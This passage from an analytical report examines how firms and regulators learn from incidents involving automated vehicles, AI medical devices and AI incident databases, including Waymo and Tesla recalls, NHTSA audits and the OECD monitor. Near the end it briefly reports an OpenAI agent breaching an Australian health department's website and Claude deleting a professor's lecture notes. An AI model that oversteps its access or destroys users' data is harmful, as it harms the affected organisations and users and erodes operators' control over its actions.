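Suppose a fleet has 12 incidents before a fix and 12 after, but drives three times as far in the later period. Incidents per mile have fallen by two-thirds, and p is about 0.007, which is much stronger evidence of improvement than the drop from 12 to 5.

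If no incidents follow the fix, one can still put a ceiling on the rate. When the chance of an incident is r per use, the chance of n uses without one is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violation, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After 30 encounters without a violation, the ceiling is about 1 in 10, which is too high to be reassuring.

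These tests assume that incidents are independent, and with software they often aren't. Every car in a fleet runs the same code, so one badly marked roadworks site can cause incidents with several cars in a night. Ten such incidents may provide little more evidence about the rate than one would. The analyst also has to choose the two periods in advance, because firms tend to act after an unusually bad month, and regression to the mean makes the next month likely to be quieter whatever the firm does.

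### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's own account and NHTSA's notices give nearly every date in the school-bus case.

| Date | Event | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent software fix | 38 |
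| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating every affected car | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query | 410 |

Waymo's engineers had noticed a rising rate of these events, found the cause and sent out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. Measured by time to remedy, 56 days is a good result. In December, the company told the press that it thought the fix was sufficient and that its cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Waymo declined the Austin district's request to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

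Austin reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The update reached the fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet, which weakens the incidents as evidence against the fix.

More seriously, NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when the remedy was complete. This finding led to recall query RQ26006, which will also look into what caused the later incidents. The query doesn't mean NHTSA has concluded that the remedy failed.

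"A majority" also doesn't show whether the rate fell. The remedy was completed 56 days after the first known event and 354 days before the query. If cars had kept passing school buses at the same daily rate, 86 percent of the incidents would have come after the remedy, so a bare majority would mean the rate had fallen substantially.

That comparison assumes that NHTSA counted incidents up to the day it opened the query, and none from before 22 September. Either assumption could be wrong. Much of the agency's data may stop around 20 January 2026, its deadline for Waymo to answer questions about the incidents. The agency had also asked for incidents going back three years. The table shows how much this matters, using a made-up figure of 60 percent for the share of incidents that came after the remedy.

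| Before the remedy | After the remedy | Share after if nothing changed | Change in rate if 60% came after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 days from the first known event | 354 days, to the opening of the query | 86% | Down 76% |
| 56 days from the first known event | 64 days, to NHTSA's January deadline | 53% | Up 31% |
| All earlier driving, about 136 million miles | About 101 million miles over 354 days | 43% | Roughly doubled |

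The mileage row assumes a steady two million miles a week. If the larger fleet averaged three million, the rate would have risen by about a third instead of doubling. The row also includes years when nobody was looking for school-bus violations, so it probably exaggerates any increase. In the comparison over 354 days, school holidays reduced the number of buses on the road, while fleet growth increased the number of cars that could meet them. These two flaws partly cancel out.

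NHTSA could resolve this with the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered in each period, but outsiders can't because the agency treats both the manufacturer's count of incidents and the total as confidential.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as Bot Mutiny reports. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, also reports the claim. The reply deserves some weight, although citations are a poor measure of behaviour because someone has to notice the violation and write a ticket. Waymo received its 12 known citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November. Receiving none by luck is very unlikely if police and schools kept issuing tickets as before.

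The same reply casts doubt on whether the original remedy worked. "Since March" suggests that citations continued until about then, some four months after Waymo finished the update it considered sufficient. If so, Waymo did improve, but because of a later change, and it took closer to six months than 56 days to reach a remedy that worked.

Nobody has published the cause of the later incidents. They could have come from a weakness in the patch, a different fault, or a later update that brought the old fault back. The last is realistic because an update created the original problem. Earlier software already had the features that keep the car from blocking other vehicles, but they didn't cause this behaviour until the August 2025 release changed the predictions they relied on.

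### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway incidents are a clearer case of recurrence because the company has listed the events. In the amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes 13 entries into freeway construction zones. One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken operational measures to make its cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

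The causes overlapped but were not identical. In Phoenix the cars didn't recognise the closure, while in the Bay Area the software in some cases gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The measures adopted after Phoenix may therefore have worked against the failure they targeted without preventing a closely related one.

Waymo then took its cars off freeways again. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter of 17 June, describes the remedy as still under development, but Waymo had started installing it on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. By 29 June, 79 days after the first known entry into a construction zone, every driverless car had the update.

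By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, another Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's freeway ban and Waymo's November recall followed.

The June update's apparent effect on the rate depends on which periods one compares. There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when the fleet was about 16 percent larger. The daily rate per vehicle fell by about 31 percent, but the one-sided p-value is about 0.24, so chance could easily explain the drop.

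A comparison that starts on 25 June looks far better for Waymo. If there were no entries between then and the end of September, the cars had 11 entries in 138 days, a fall of nearly 80 percent per vehicle (p < 0.001). But this compares a spring period that begins and ends with incidents to a much longer one that includes a quiet summer. The entries also came in clusters, with seven of the first 13 on a single day, so both p-values are too low. The update may well have helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

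Even this much would be difficult using a public database. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports on AI failures, groups all 13 spring entries into one record. That is a sensible way to describe them, since one recall covers them all, but an analyst counting records would find one incident where Waymo reported 13.

The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, because no other version could drive on freeways without a human. The November recall also covers the sixth generation. If sixth-generation cars were among those that entered closed lanes in the autumn, Waymo had failed to apply to one product what it had learned from another, which would be worse than an imperfect patch.

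Waymo filed a second recall on the same day in November, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It seems fairer to treat this case as a new problem, since reading an officer's signals is a different skill from recognising a row of cones. It would still count as another repeat under the broadest category in the earlier table.

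### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's case differs because the failure involves the driver, who has to stay attentive while Autopilot steers and controls speed. NHTSA investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive, and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars and promised an update with better controls on when and how drivers could use the system.

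Tesla delivered the update to most cars quickly, and few conventional recalls come close to its completion rate. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports 1,821,966 remedied cars (90 percent) in the first quarter of 2024 and 2,007,492 (99 percent) by the end of 2025.

NHTSA nonetheless opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, 135 days after Tesla filed Recall 23V838. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the remedy and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. The agency was also concerned that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and that a driver could easily reverse that part. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall didn't include them.

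A remedy can therefore be weak even with a completion rate of 99 percent, because the rate counts cars that received the software, not drivers who paid more attention. Completion is a much more useful measure when the repair is a new airbag than when it is a setting the owner can turn off.

NHTSA's notice lists 20 crashes but no mileage, so we can't calculate a crash rate from it. The right measure of exposure would be miles driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. But the crash rate per Autopilot mile could fall even if nobody drives better. If stricter warnings annoy careless drivers into switching Autopilot off, more careful drivers will account for the remaining miles. Whether the public benefited would then depend on how safely the careless drivers drive without Autopilot.

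NHTSA's tests of updated cars avoid some of this difficulty. A tester can check whether the system still lets an inattentive driver keep using it, without waiting for enough crashes to analyze statistically. These tests can show within weeks that a remedy is weak, but not how many crashes it prevents.

### New devices based on recalled ones

A fault in one company's medical device can recur in another company's product. In the FDA's 510(k) pathway, a manufacturer compares its new device to an existing one, called the predicate. Other manufacturers can normally still rely on a predicate after its maker recalls it, so the FDA can in effect approve the same fault again if a new device copies the faulty feature.

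The natural test is to compare later recall rates for devices whose predicates were recalled and devices whose predicates were not. A higher rate in the first group would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that faults pass from predicates to later devices, because some types of device are riskier than others. A new infusion pump is likely to have a recalled predicate because many infusion pumps have been recalled, and it is likely to be recalled itself for the same reason. The test should therefore compare devices of the same type that have been on the market for the same number of years.

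If the predicate was recalled after the FDA cleared the new device, the agency could not have learned from that recall when it made its decision. Some new devices are repaired versions of the recalled one, and choosing that predicate is then evidence of learning. To separate inherited faults from repaired ones, a researcher has to read the reasons for both recalls.

Few AI devices have been recalled so far. Lee and colleagues found only 60 among 950, and splitting these by predicate, device type and cause would leave a handful in each group. An error in a shared model or data set could spread in the same way without appearing in any chain of predicates.

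### Do fast fixes work?

Waymo issued two software remedies quickly, and incidents followed both. Tesla issued its remedy after an investigation that began in 2021, and NHTSA doubted the remedy within months. These cases show that neither speed nor a long investigation guarantees an effective remedy. They can't show whether fast remedies work less often than slow ones, because NHTSA opens recall queries when it suspects a problem, and fast remedies that worked attract no query and little news. A fair test would follow a random sample of software recalls, each for the same amount of exposure.

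Faster fixes could be linked to either more or fewer repeat incidents. A team in a hurry has less time to test, and may fix the one mechanism it has found while missing others like it. But a team that can find a cause and update thousands of cars within weeks probably also has good logs and good engineers, which should make its fixes better.

A partial fix can also be worth releasing early. Suppose a fault causes 10 incidents a month. A patch after one month would halve the rate, and a full repair after six months would end it. Over a year, the patch alone leaves 65 incidents, the full repair alone leaves 60, and doing both leaves 35. But the firm may declare the matter closed after the patch, so the most useful habit may be to treat every quick fix as provisional until there is evidence that it worked.

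For common failures, that evidence needn't take long to collect. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in every 1,000 it meets, and the fleet meets 500 on each school day. Six school days without a violation after the update would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen. NHTSA opened its query 354 days after Waymo's update, and past queries in the Inspector General's sample stayed open for 488 days on average. Waymo could check much sooner. It presumably had to count its cars' encounters with school buses to say that they handled them better than human drivers. Publishing those counts by software version would settle most of the argument about the remedy.

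## Changes to rules and oversight

Remedies and repeat incidents mainly show whether firms have learned. To see whether a regulator has learned, researchers have to look at what it requires, what it investigates and how its own staff work. New rules are easy to count, but a count gives a minor clarification the same weight as a ban and misses changes an agency makes without writing a rule.

### What to count and how to code it

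Five kinds of change matter:

- A binding rule requires or forbids something, and a court can enforce it.
- Guidance sets out what an agency recommends. Firms may meet the law in another way.
- A reporting duty makes firms supply information but leaves their products alone.
- An enforcement practice is the way an agency uses powers it already has.
- A budget or staffing change alters how much of this work the agency can do.

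Changes in enforcement practice are the easiest to overlook. NHTSA's October 2021 letter to Tesla about the company's duty to file recalls changed no rule, but it was relevant to every carmaker that sends out software updates.

An analyst can then record the same facts about each change:

- Dates: when the agency proposed it, issued it and put it into effect, and when it expires.
- Trigger: whether the agency's stated reasons name a particular incident, a pattern of incidents or neither.
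- Strength: which of the five kinds it is, and what penalty backs it.
- Scope: which firms and products it covers.
- Earlier plans: the oldest dated draft, petition or recommendation that asks for much the same thing.
- Direction: whether it tightens or loosens what firms must do.

Two people should code each change separately and compare results, since identifying its trigger and direction takes judgement. Dates also need care, since NHTSA's own documents give both 5 and 12 August 2021 for the first amendment to its crash-reporting order.

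### Arguing that an incident caused a rule

The claim that an incident caused a change in rules or oversight is stronger when the change closely fits the failure, comes sooner than existing plans called for, and was not also made in places that had no such incident.

The Firestone case does well on the first test. In September 2000, Congress held hearings on deaths caused by Firestone tyres whose treads had separated. According to *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, lawmakers complained that NHTSA's defects office had too little data on the tyres and had missed the trend in the data it did have. In October 2000, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which makes manufacturers regularly send NHTSA "early warning" data, such as deaths, injuries and warranty claims.

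A rule change that follows an incident may be a coincidence. Suppose an agency makes four changes a year at random times. The chance that at least one falls within six months after any given date is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent, so a change soon after an incident is very weak evidence that the incident caused it. If only one change in 40 concerns the subject of the incident, the chance of a match drops to about 5 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how closely the change fits the incident.

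Political timing is harder to rule out, because an incident may determine when a rule is adopted but not whether it is. A law can also have several causes. The TREAD Act also required NHTSA to improve child restraints, which are unrelated to tyre treads. Lawmakers seem to have used the occasion to pass other measures they wanted, so an analyst should code each provision of a law separately.

The date of a law reveals little about learning, as the rules that followed the TREAD Act show. NHTSA proposed the early warning rule in December 2001 and began to receive manufacturers' field reports in June 2004. According to DOT OIG's *Follow-Up Audit of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2004), NHTSA took 2.1 years on average to issue the major TREAD Act rules, compared with 3.0 years for its parent department. NHTSA had to rewrite one of those rules, on tyre-pressure warnings, after a court overturned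 it.

A decade later, the data that Congress had asked for within weeks of Firestone was much less useful than it had hoped. ODI's own investigative chiefs considered the aggregate data of little use, because manufacturers categorised the same fault in different ways. ODI's director told auditors the office relied on the "honor system", according to DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015). One manufacturer had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. ODI discovered in 2004 that a maker of recreational vehicles was not reporting as required, but took no action until 2014.

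### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's main rule change on automated driving is also a reporting requirement. Standing General Order 2021-01, issued on 29 June 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes in which either an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed (Level 2) was in use. The White House budget office approved this data collection for only six months, so by December NHTSA (2021) was asking for an extension.

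NHTSA does not appear to tie any version of the order to a particular crash. It gives general reasons, such as the rapid evolution of the technology and its testing on public roads, so a researcher coding the order from its text alone would record no incident as its cause.

In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with systems like Autopilot in use. NHTSA issued its order nearly four years later. The order covers crashes but not miles, which is one reason the exposure figures for robotaxis are so poor.

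The order may have had causes other than Williston. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and more Autopilot crashes followed. The NTSB had been asking for years, but the order came five months after a new president took office. Most likely, the order's content came from the crashes and its timing from the change of government. If so, NHTSA took five years to learn something from Williston.

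NHTSA has amended the order three times:

- NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original after about six weeks, too soon to reflect much experience.
- The second amendment took effect in May 2023. It introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and revised the definition of when a system counts as engaged. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, write that it addressed industry concerns and formalised things NHTSA already required in practice.
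- The third took effect in June 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline, which had applied to the most serious crashes, and gave companies five days instead, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

The 2023 changes seem to reflect useful lessons from running the order, rather than lessons from an incident. The 2025 changes are more contentious. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a five-day report for a crash whose only serious consequence is that a vehicle needs towing if the car has an automated driving system, but not if it has only Level 2 assistance. Crashes involving death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist still require a five-day report for both. Minor crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

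The reporting duty lasts three years from the third amendment, so it expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. Some people had expected it to be repealed, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA has since asked for an extension of its permission to collect the reports.

Each amendment also breaks the data series. If fewer Level 2 crashes appear after June 2025, part of the fall will come from the new threshold. NHTSA also says that companies had sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. It now charts crashes by the system in use instead of the system installed. To measure a trend, researchers would need to compare only crashes that every version of the order would have covered.

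### Automated vehicle rules in 2025 and 2026

The third amendment was part of a wider framework that the Department of Transportation announced in April 2025. Foley & Lardner list its three principles as prioritising safety on public roads, removing unnecessary regulatory barriers and enabling commercial deployment. NHTSA also opened its exemption programme for automated vehicles to cars built in the United States. An exemption lets a company run vehicles that don't meet every federal standard, such as those without a steering wheel. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to rewrite several standards that assume a human driver.

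None of this work responds to an incident. Congress requires NHTSA to report on it twice a year and wants the rules modernised so that the country can deploy the technology safely and "not cede leadership to global competitors".

In the same period, however, ODI investigated Waymo over school buses, oversaw the recalls over floods and freeways, and opened a recall query. NHTSA's response to AI incidents in 2025 and 2026 consists almost entirely of enforcement, and it would score zero on an index of new rules.

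### FDA guidance on AI devices

The FDA's two main documents on AI devices are guidance, so neither binds manufacturers. The first deals with planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device, which suits AI badly because developers often retrain their models. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without a new submission.

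The FDA raised the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. The other document, a January 2025 draft on managing AI devices over their whole life cycle, recommends what a manufacturer should document about its data, model and plans for monitoring performance after sale.

In both documents, the FDA bases its reasoning on the nature of the technology, for example that a model can become less accurate when patients differ from those in its training data. It does not present either document as a response to a recall or an injury. The plans could still matter for learning, because a firm that has one can correct some faults without waiting for a review.

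| Change | Issued | Kind | Named incident | Direction | Earlier plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash-reporting order | June 2021 | Reporting duty | No | Tighter | NTSB recommendation, 2017 |
| Second amendment | April 2023 | Reporting duty | No | Mixed | NHTSA's existing practice |
| Third amendment | April 2025 | Reporting duty | No | Mostly looser | None found |
| Exemptions for US-built automated vehicles | April 2025 | Use of existing powers | No | Looser | Programme for imported vehicles |
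| FDA guidance on planned changes | December 2024 | Guidance | No | Looser procedure | Discussion paper, 2019 |
| FDA guidance on life cycle | January 2025 (draft) | Guidance | No | Tighter, if firms follow it | FDA work on AI since 2019 |

A regulator that acts before anyone is hurt will also have "No" in every row. Acting early is better than learning from injuries, so the column shows where a rule came from but can't be used to grade regulators.

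### Auditing the same office six times

Repeated audits test the regulator more directly. A weakness that auditors find again after the agency promised to fix it is the regulatory equivalent of a repeat incident. The inspector general has published six main audits of ODI or its recall work, and four followed a scandal.

The 2002 audit followed the Firestone tire failures, and the 2004 audit checked on progress. DOT OIG's *Process Improvements Are Needed for Identifying and Addressing Vehicle Safety Defects* (2011) followed the unintended acceleration of Toyota cars, including a crash that killed a highway patrol officer and three relatives. The 2015 audit concerned General Motors ignition switches that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, a defect linked to more than 110 deaths. Congress ordered the next audit, DOT OIG's *NHTSA's Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls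 Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), after airbags made by Takata sprayed metal fragments at drivers and passengers. DOT OIG began the 2023 audit on its own initiative.

| Weakness | 2002 | 2004 | 2011 | 2015 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | No set method | Panel created, procedures unfinished | No set method for requesting outside tests | Criteria unclear | Decisions on recall concerns poorly justified | Procedures not followed |
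| Records of decisions and evidence | – | Improved | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Data and databases | Flawed | Late, over budget, limited | Complaints not tracked | Inconsistent data | Completion rates unverified | Systems not integrated |
| Training and supervision | Training needed | Training needed | No formal training | Training plan unused | Weak supervision | Weak supervision |

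(A dash means that the weakness was not among the main findings.)

In the row on records, ODI seems to have actually forgotten something it had learned. In 2002, auditors recommended a panel to review proposed investigations. By 2004, ODI had a panel that recorded why it turned proposals down. In November 2007, ODI considered investigating airbags that had failed to deploy in the General Motors cars, decided against it, and left no record of why. In 2011, auditors again criticised the panel's records. They may have applied a stricter standard than in 2004, but the 2007 decision would fail any standard because ODI didn't record its reasons.

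In the same case, a state trooper's report sent to ODI in 2007 identified the ignition switch as a possible cause. Two staff members read it, but neither noted the link. The one screener assigned to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over the task. Argyris and Schon warned about this kind of loss.

### Adopted on paper

The most useful audit for anyone designing a measure is DOT OIG's *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Ensure NHTSA's Full Implementation* (2016), which followed up on the ten recommendations from 2011. NHTSA had completed the agreed actions for all ten, but the auditors judged that ODI had adequately implemented only three. For most of the others, staff didn't meet the auditors' standard for consistency, which was applying the new procedures in at least 90 percent of cases.

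For example, ODI agreed in 2012 that investigators would justify late investigations and get the director's approval. The auditors examined 33 late investigations opened after that. Twenty-three had no written justification, and none had the director's approval. In March 2013, the inspector general closed a recommendation about evidence because ODI had produced a checklist. Investigators used the checklist in four of the 36 preliminary evaluations opened between then and December.

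Inspector General Scovel (2014), in *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*, warned the Senate that the effects of the new processes were unknown and would depend on whether ODI used them. NHTSA would have scored 100 percent on a measure based on closed recommendations, but it scores 30 percent on one based on use.

Audit recommendations can also be slow to close. The auditors asked for an assessment of ODI's staffing needs in October 2011. *NHTSA's Oversight of Vehicle Safety Defects and Highway Safety Grants* (Comé, 2014) reported that NHTSA had promised it for May 2014, then for November. NHTSA delivered it in April 2015. ODI's training budget that year was about $170 per employee, compared with about $4,500 at the NTSB.

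Timeliness seems to have worsened. Investigations missed ODI's targets in 55 percent of the 2011 sample, 75 percent of preliminary evaluations sampled from 2012 and 2013, and 96 percent of the sample from 2018 and 2019. The samples mix different types of investigation, so they show only a rough trend. *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* also describes databases that ODI adopted as a six-month stopgap but used for nearly six years.

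ODI's record can be partly defended. Auditors are paid to find faults, and missing documents are the easiest to find. ODI's workload also grew, from about 40,000 complaints a year in the 2000s to nearly twice as many in 2019, so it might have done much worse without the reforms. The 2011 auditors found that ODI had followed its procedures on Toyota, and a NASA study broadly supported ODI's conclusions. The recall division made a small improvement in 2016, when it began to check each year's files for missing documents, which nobody had done before. It found gaps in 180 of 869 recalls.

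These points explain some of the record but not why the weaknesses recur. Scandals can't explain that either, because the audit that no scandal prompted found much the same weaknesses. ODI seems able to adopt procedures well but not to keep them in use. The pattern may extend beyond ODI. FreightWaves' *OIG report flags ongoing safety challenges for DOT in highway safety* says that auditors in July 2025 also found inadequate procedures in NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations Program.

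### GAO and the FDA, 2011 and 2025

In June 2011, GAO published reviews of medical device recalls and vehicle recalls a day apart. The FDA later implemented GAO's recommendations on device recalls. When the inspector general checked in 2018, NHTSA still had not carried out a GAO recommendation to analyse its recall data for trends and good practice. By the usual measure, the FDA learned faster than NHTSA.

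GAO's second review of device recalls, in December 2025, found that the FDA had missed its target for terminating recalls because it lacked resources. GAO has kept the FDA's oversight of medical products on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2009, in part because of staffing problems that are still only partly solved. GAO made two new recommendations: that the health department plan the workforce for device recalls, and assess whether the FDA needs more authority over recalls that manufacturers start. The department agreed to the first and is considering the second.

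The FDA may have learned what GAO told it in 2011 but then lacked the staff to act on it. The number of devices it oversees has grown by about 15,000 since 2016. For the officials concerned, it seems fair to call this a failure of resources rather than of learning. But the institution includes whoever sets its budget, and patients with faulty devices face the same risk either way.

### How the NTSB keeps track

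The NTSB can only recommend changes, so its influence depends on whether others adopt them. It keeps a public record of each recommendation. Recipients write back to say what they intend to do, and federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply. The board then classifies the response. A recommendation can stay open with an acceptable or unacceptable response, or close because the recipient acted, found an acceptable alternative or failed to act.

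That last status is valuable because it keeps a refusal visible in the NTSB's records after the next accident. Many tracking systems let refused recommendations lapse without notice.

The NTSB has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and reports that recipients have adopted over 80 percent of them. About the same share of recommendations led to action on Swedish railways. The NTSB's figure has the same weakness as NHTSA's ten out of ten, because the board mostly judges the action that a recipient reports and does not return years later to see whether staff still follow the new procedure. It also counts a revised manual and a redesigned aircraft part equally, so investigators could raise the adoption rate by recommending less demanding changes.

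The 2017 recommendation on automated driving data shows the problem with yes-or-no scoring. NHTSA now collects the crashes but not the miles.

### Is a relaxed rule a forgotten lesson?

When NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting order in 2025, it said the changes drew on experience with earlier versions and kept the safety benefits "while reducing unnecessary burdens". If so, relaxing the rule was a form of learning. Regulators write first versions of rules with little evidence and often ask for too much. If an agency can only add requirements, its staff end up reading thousands of trivial reports and missing the important one, which is roughly what happened to ODI's complaint screeners. The longer deadline is easy to defend, since a report written within a day of a crash will often lack detail.

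When a rule works, it prevents the accidents that would show it is still needed. People forget the original accident while firms keep paying to comply, so pressure to relax the rule grows whether or not the danger has passed. The framework behind the 2025 changes also aims to speed up deployment, and an agency with that aim will be inclined to judge regulatory burdens unnecessary.

Whether loosening a rule counts as learning or forgetting depends on whether the agency tested the rule first. NHTSA could have counted how many reports of Level 2 crashes with nothing worse than a tow had ever contributed to an investigation. If none of 1,000 such reports had, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 ever would, and dropping them would be sensible. The order's stated reasons include no such figure. NHTSA may have done the analysis internally, but on the public record,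 the change to the tow-away rule is not clearly learning or forgetting.

Exempting a driverless car from a standard that requires a control for a human driver, by contrast, does not undo a lesson from a driverless crash, because no such crash led to the standard. The exemption may still be unwise if the standard turns out to protect people in a way its drafters never had to consider.

A regulator that wrongly loosens a reporting duty loses the data that would have revealed the mistake. For example, crash data can show NHTSA that it was wrong to relax a headlight standard, but NHTSA loses that check if it wrongly stops collecting reports of certain crashes. It could reduce this risk, with little extra reporting, by continuing to ask for the discontinued reports from one randomly chosen month each year.

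## What the OECD monitor and other incident databases record

Makers of cars and medical devices must file reports with a regulator. For most other uses of AI, such as chatbots, hiring software and deepfake fraud, hardly any agency keeps dated records of what went wrong and what the firm did next. Researchers comparing responses across these fields mostly rely on press reports from three public collections: the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and AIAAIC, a repository of "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

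### How the OECD monitor turns news into entries

The monitor's raw material comes from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". According to the OECD, its software then works through these steps every day:

1. It retrieves events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, about 1,000 a day.
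2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. A larger model then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models label each article in the same way from its text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an incident's three articles look like hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
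4. Another model writes a title, a summary and tags for country, industry and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the event becomes a new entry.

The OECD monitor adds articles to an incident's entry for only four days after the event. The OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. Four days is enough to catch the peak of press coverage but far too short to study responses, since even Waymo's fairly quick school-bus update took 56 days.

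The monitor also seems to leave out much of the news about responses. On the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, notes under the entries explain their labels and mention another category, "Complementary Information", for updates on past incidents and responses to them. The public list contains only incidents and hazards, so the software apparently classifies news about responses and then excludes it.

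When the monitor does record a response, the entry's date can be misleading. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department's website. The monitor's entry on the breach is dated 10 November, and its headline is that Australia is setting up an AI regulator. Anyone who took that date for the date of the breach would conclude that the government responded the same day, when it took about five months. If the monitor also has an entry from June, a simple count would include the breach twice.

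### Totals and trends

The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 12 November 2026. Seven of the 20 newest entries were hazards, including a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Nobody can remedy a forecast, so an analyst should remove such entries before calculating how often firms respond. The other 13 entries were incidents, which were also mixed and included a fraudster's use of ChatGPT to forge a £154 million takeover bid, Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs, and the accidental deletion of a law professor's lecture notes by Anthropic's model Claude.

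The number of incidents is rising, but not as a share of AI news. The monitor's team reported at a conference in January 2026 that the share was stable (OECD (2026) in the programme), and by November it had fallen, according to the monitor's front page. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go.

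Incidents can fall as a share of AI news without AI becoming safer. Suppose product launches and stock-market listings double the number of AI events in the news from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, while reported incidents rise from 30 to 45. The share falls from 3 percent to 2.25 percent even though the press is reporting 50 percent more incidents. Neither the share nor the count measures the rate of failure per use, which requires data on how much AI is used.

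The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques, and has been relabelling earlier entries to make them consistent. Researchers who compare years should check that all the earlier entries they use have been relabelled.

### The AIID and AIAAIC

The AIID relies more on people. Members of the public submit press reports, and editors review them and group those about the same incident. A language model then classifies the harm and separately rates its severity, according to the AI Incident Database. The founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began the work in late 2018 because AI lacked the collective memory of failures that aviation had. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to AI Index figures that RockCyber cites. Its editors describe the record as "always a fraction"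 of what happens (AI Incident Database, 2026).

Volunteers around the world maintain AIAAIC. Its entries have fields for consequences and responses as well as the developer, technology and harm, so it is the most natural of the three for studying what happens after an incident.

### The 29 criteria

The OECD has also designed a standard form for reporting incidents, which it plans to add to the monitor so people can submit cases directly. Perset and colleagues drew up 88 candidate criteria for the form from four sources: the AIID, the monitor, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others to fill gaps. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory.

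| Dimension | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
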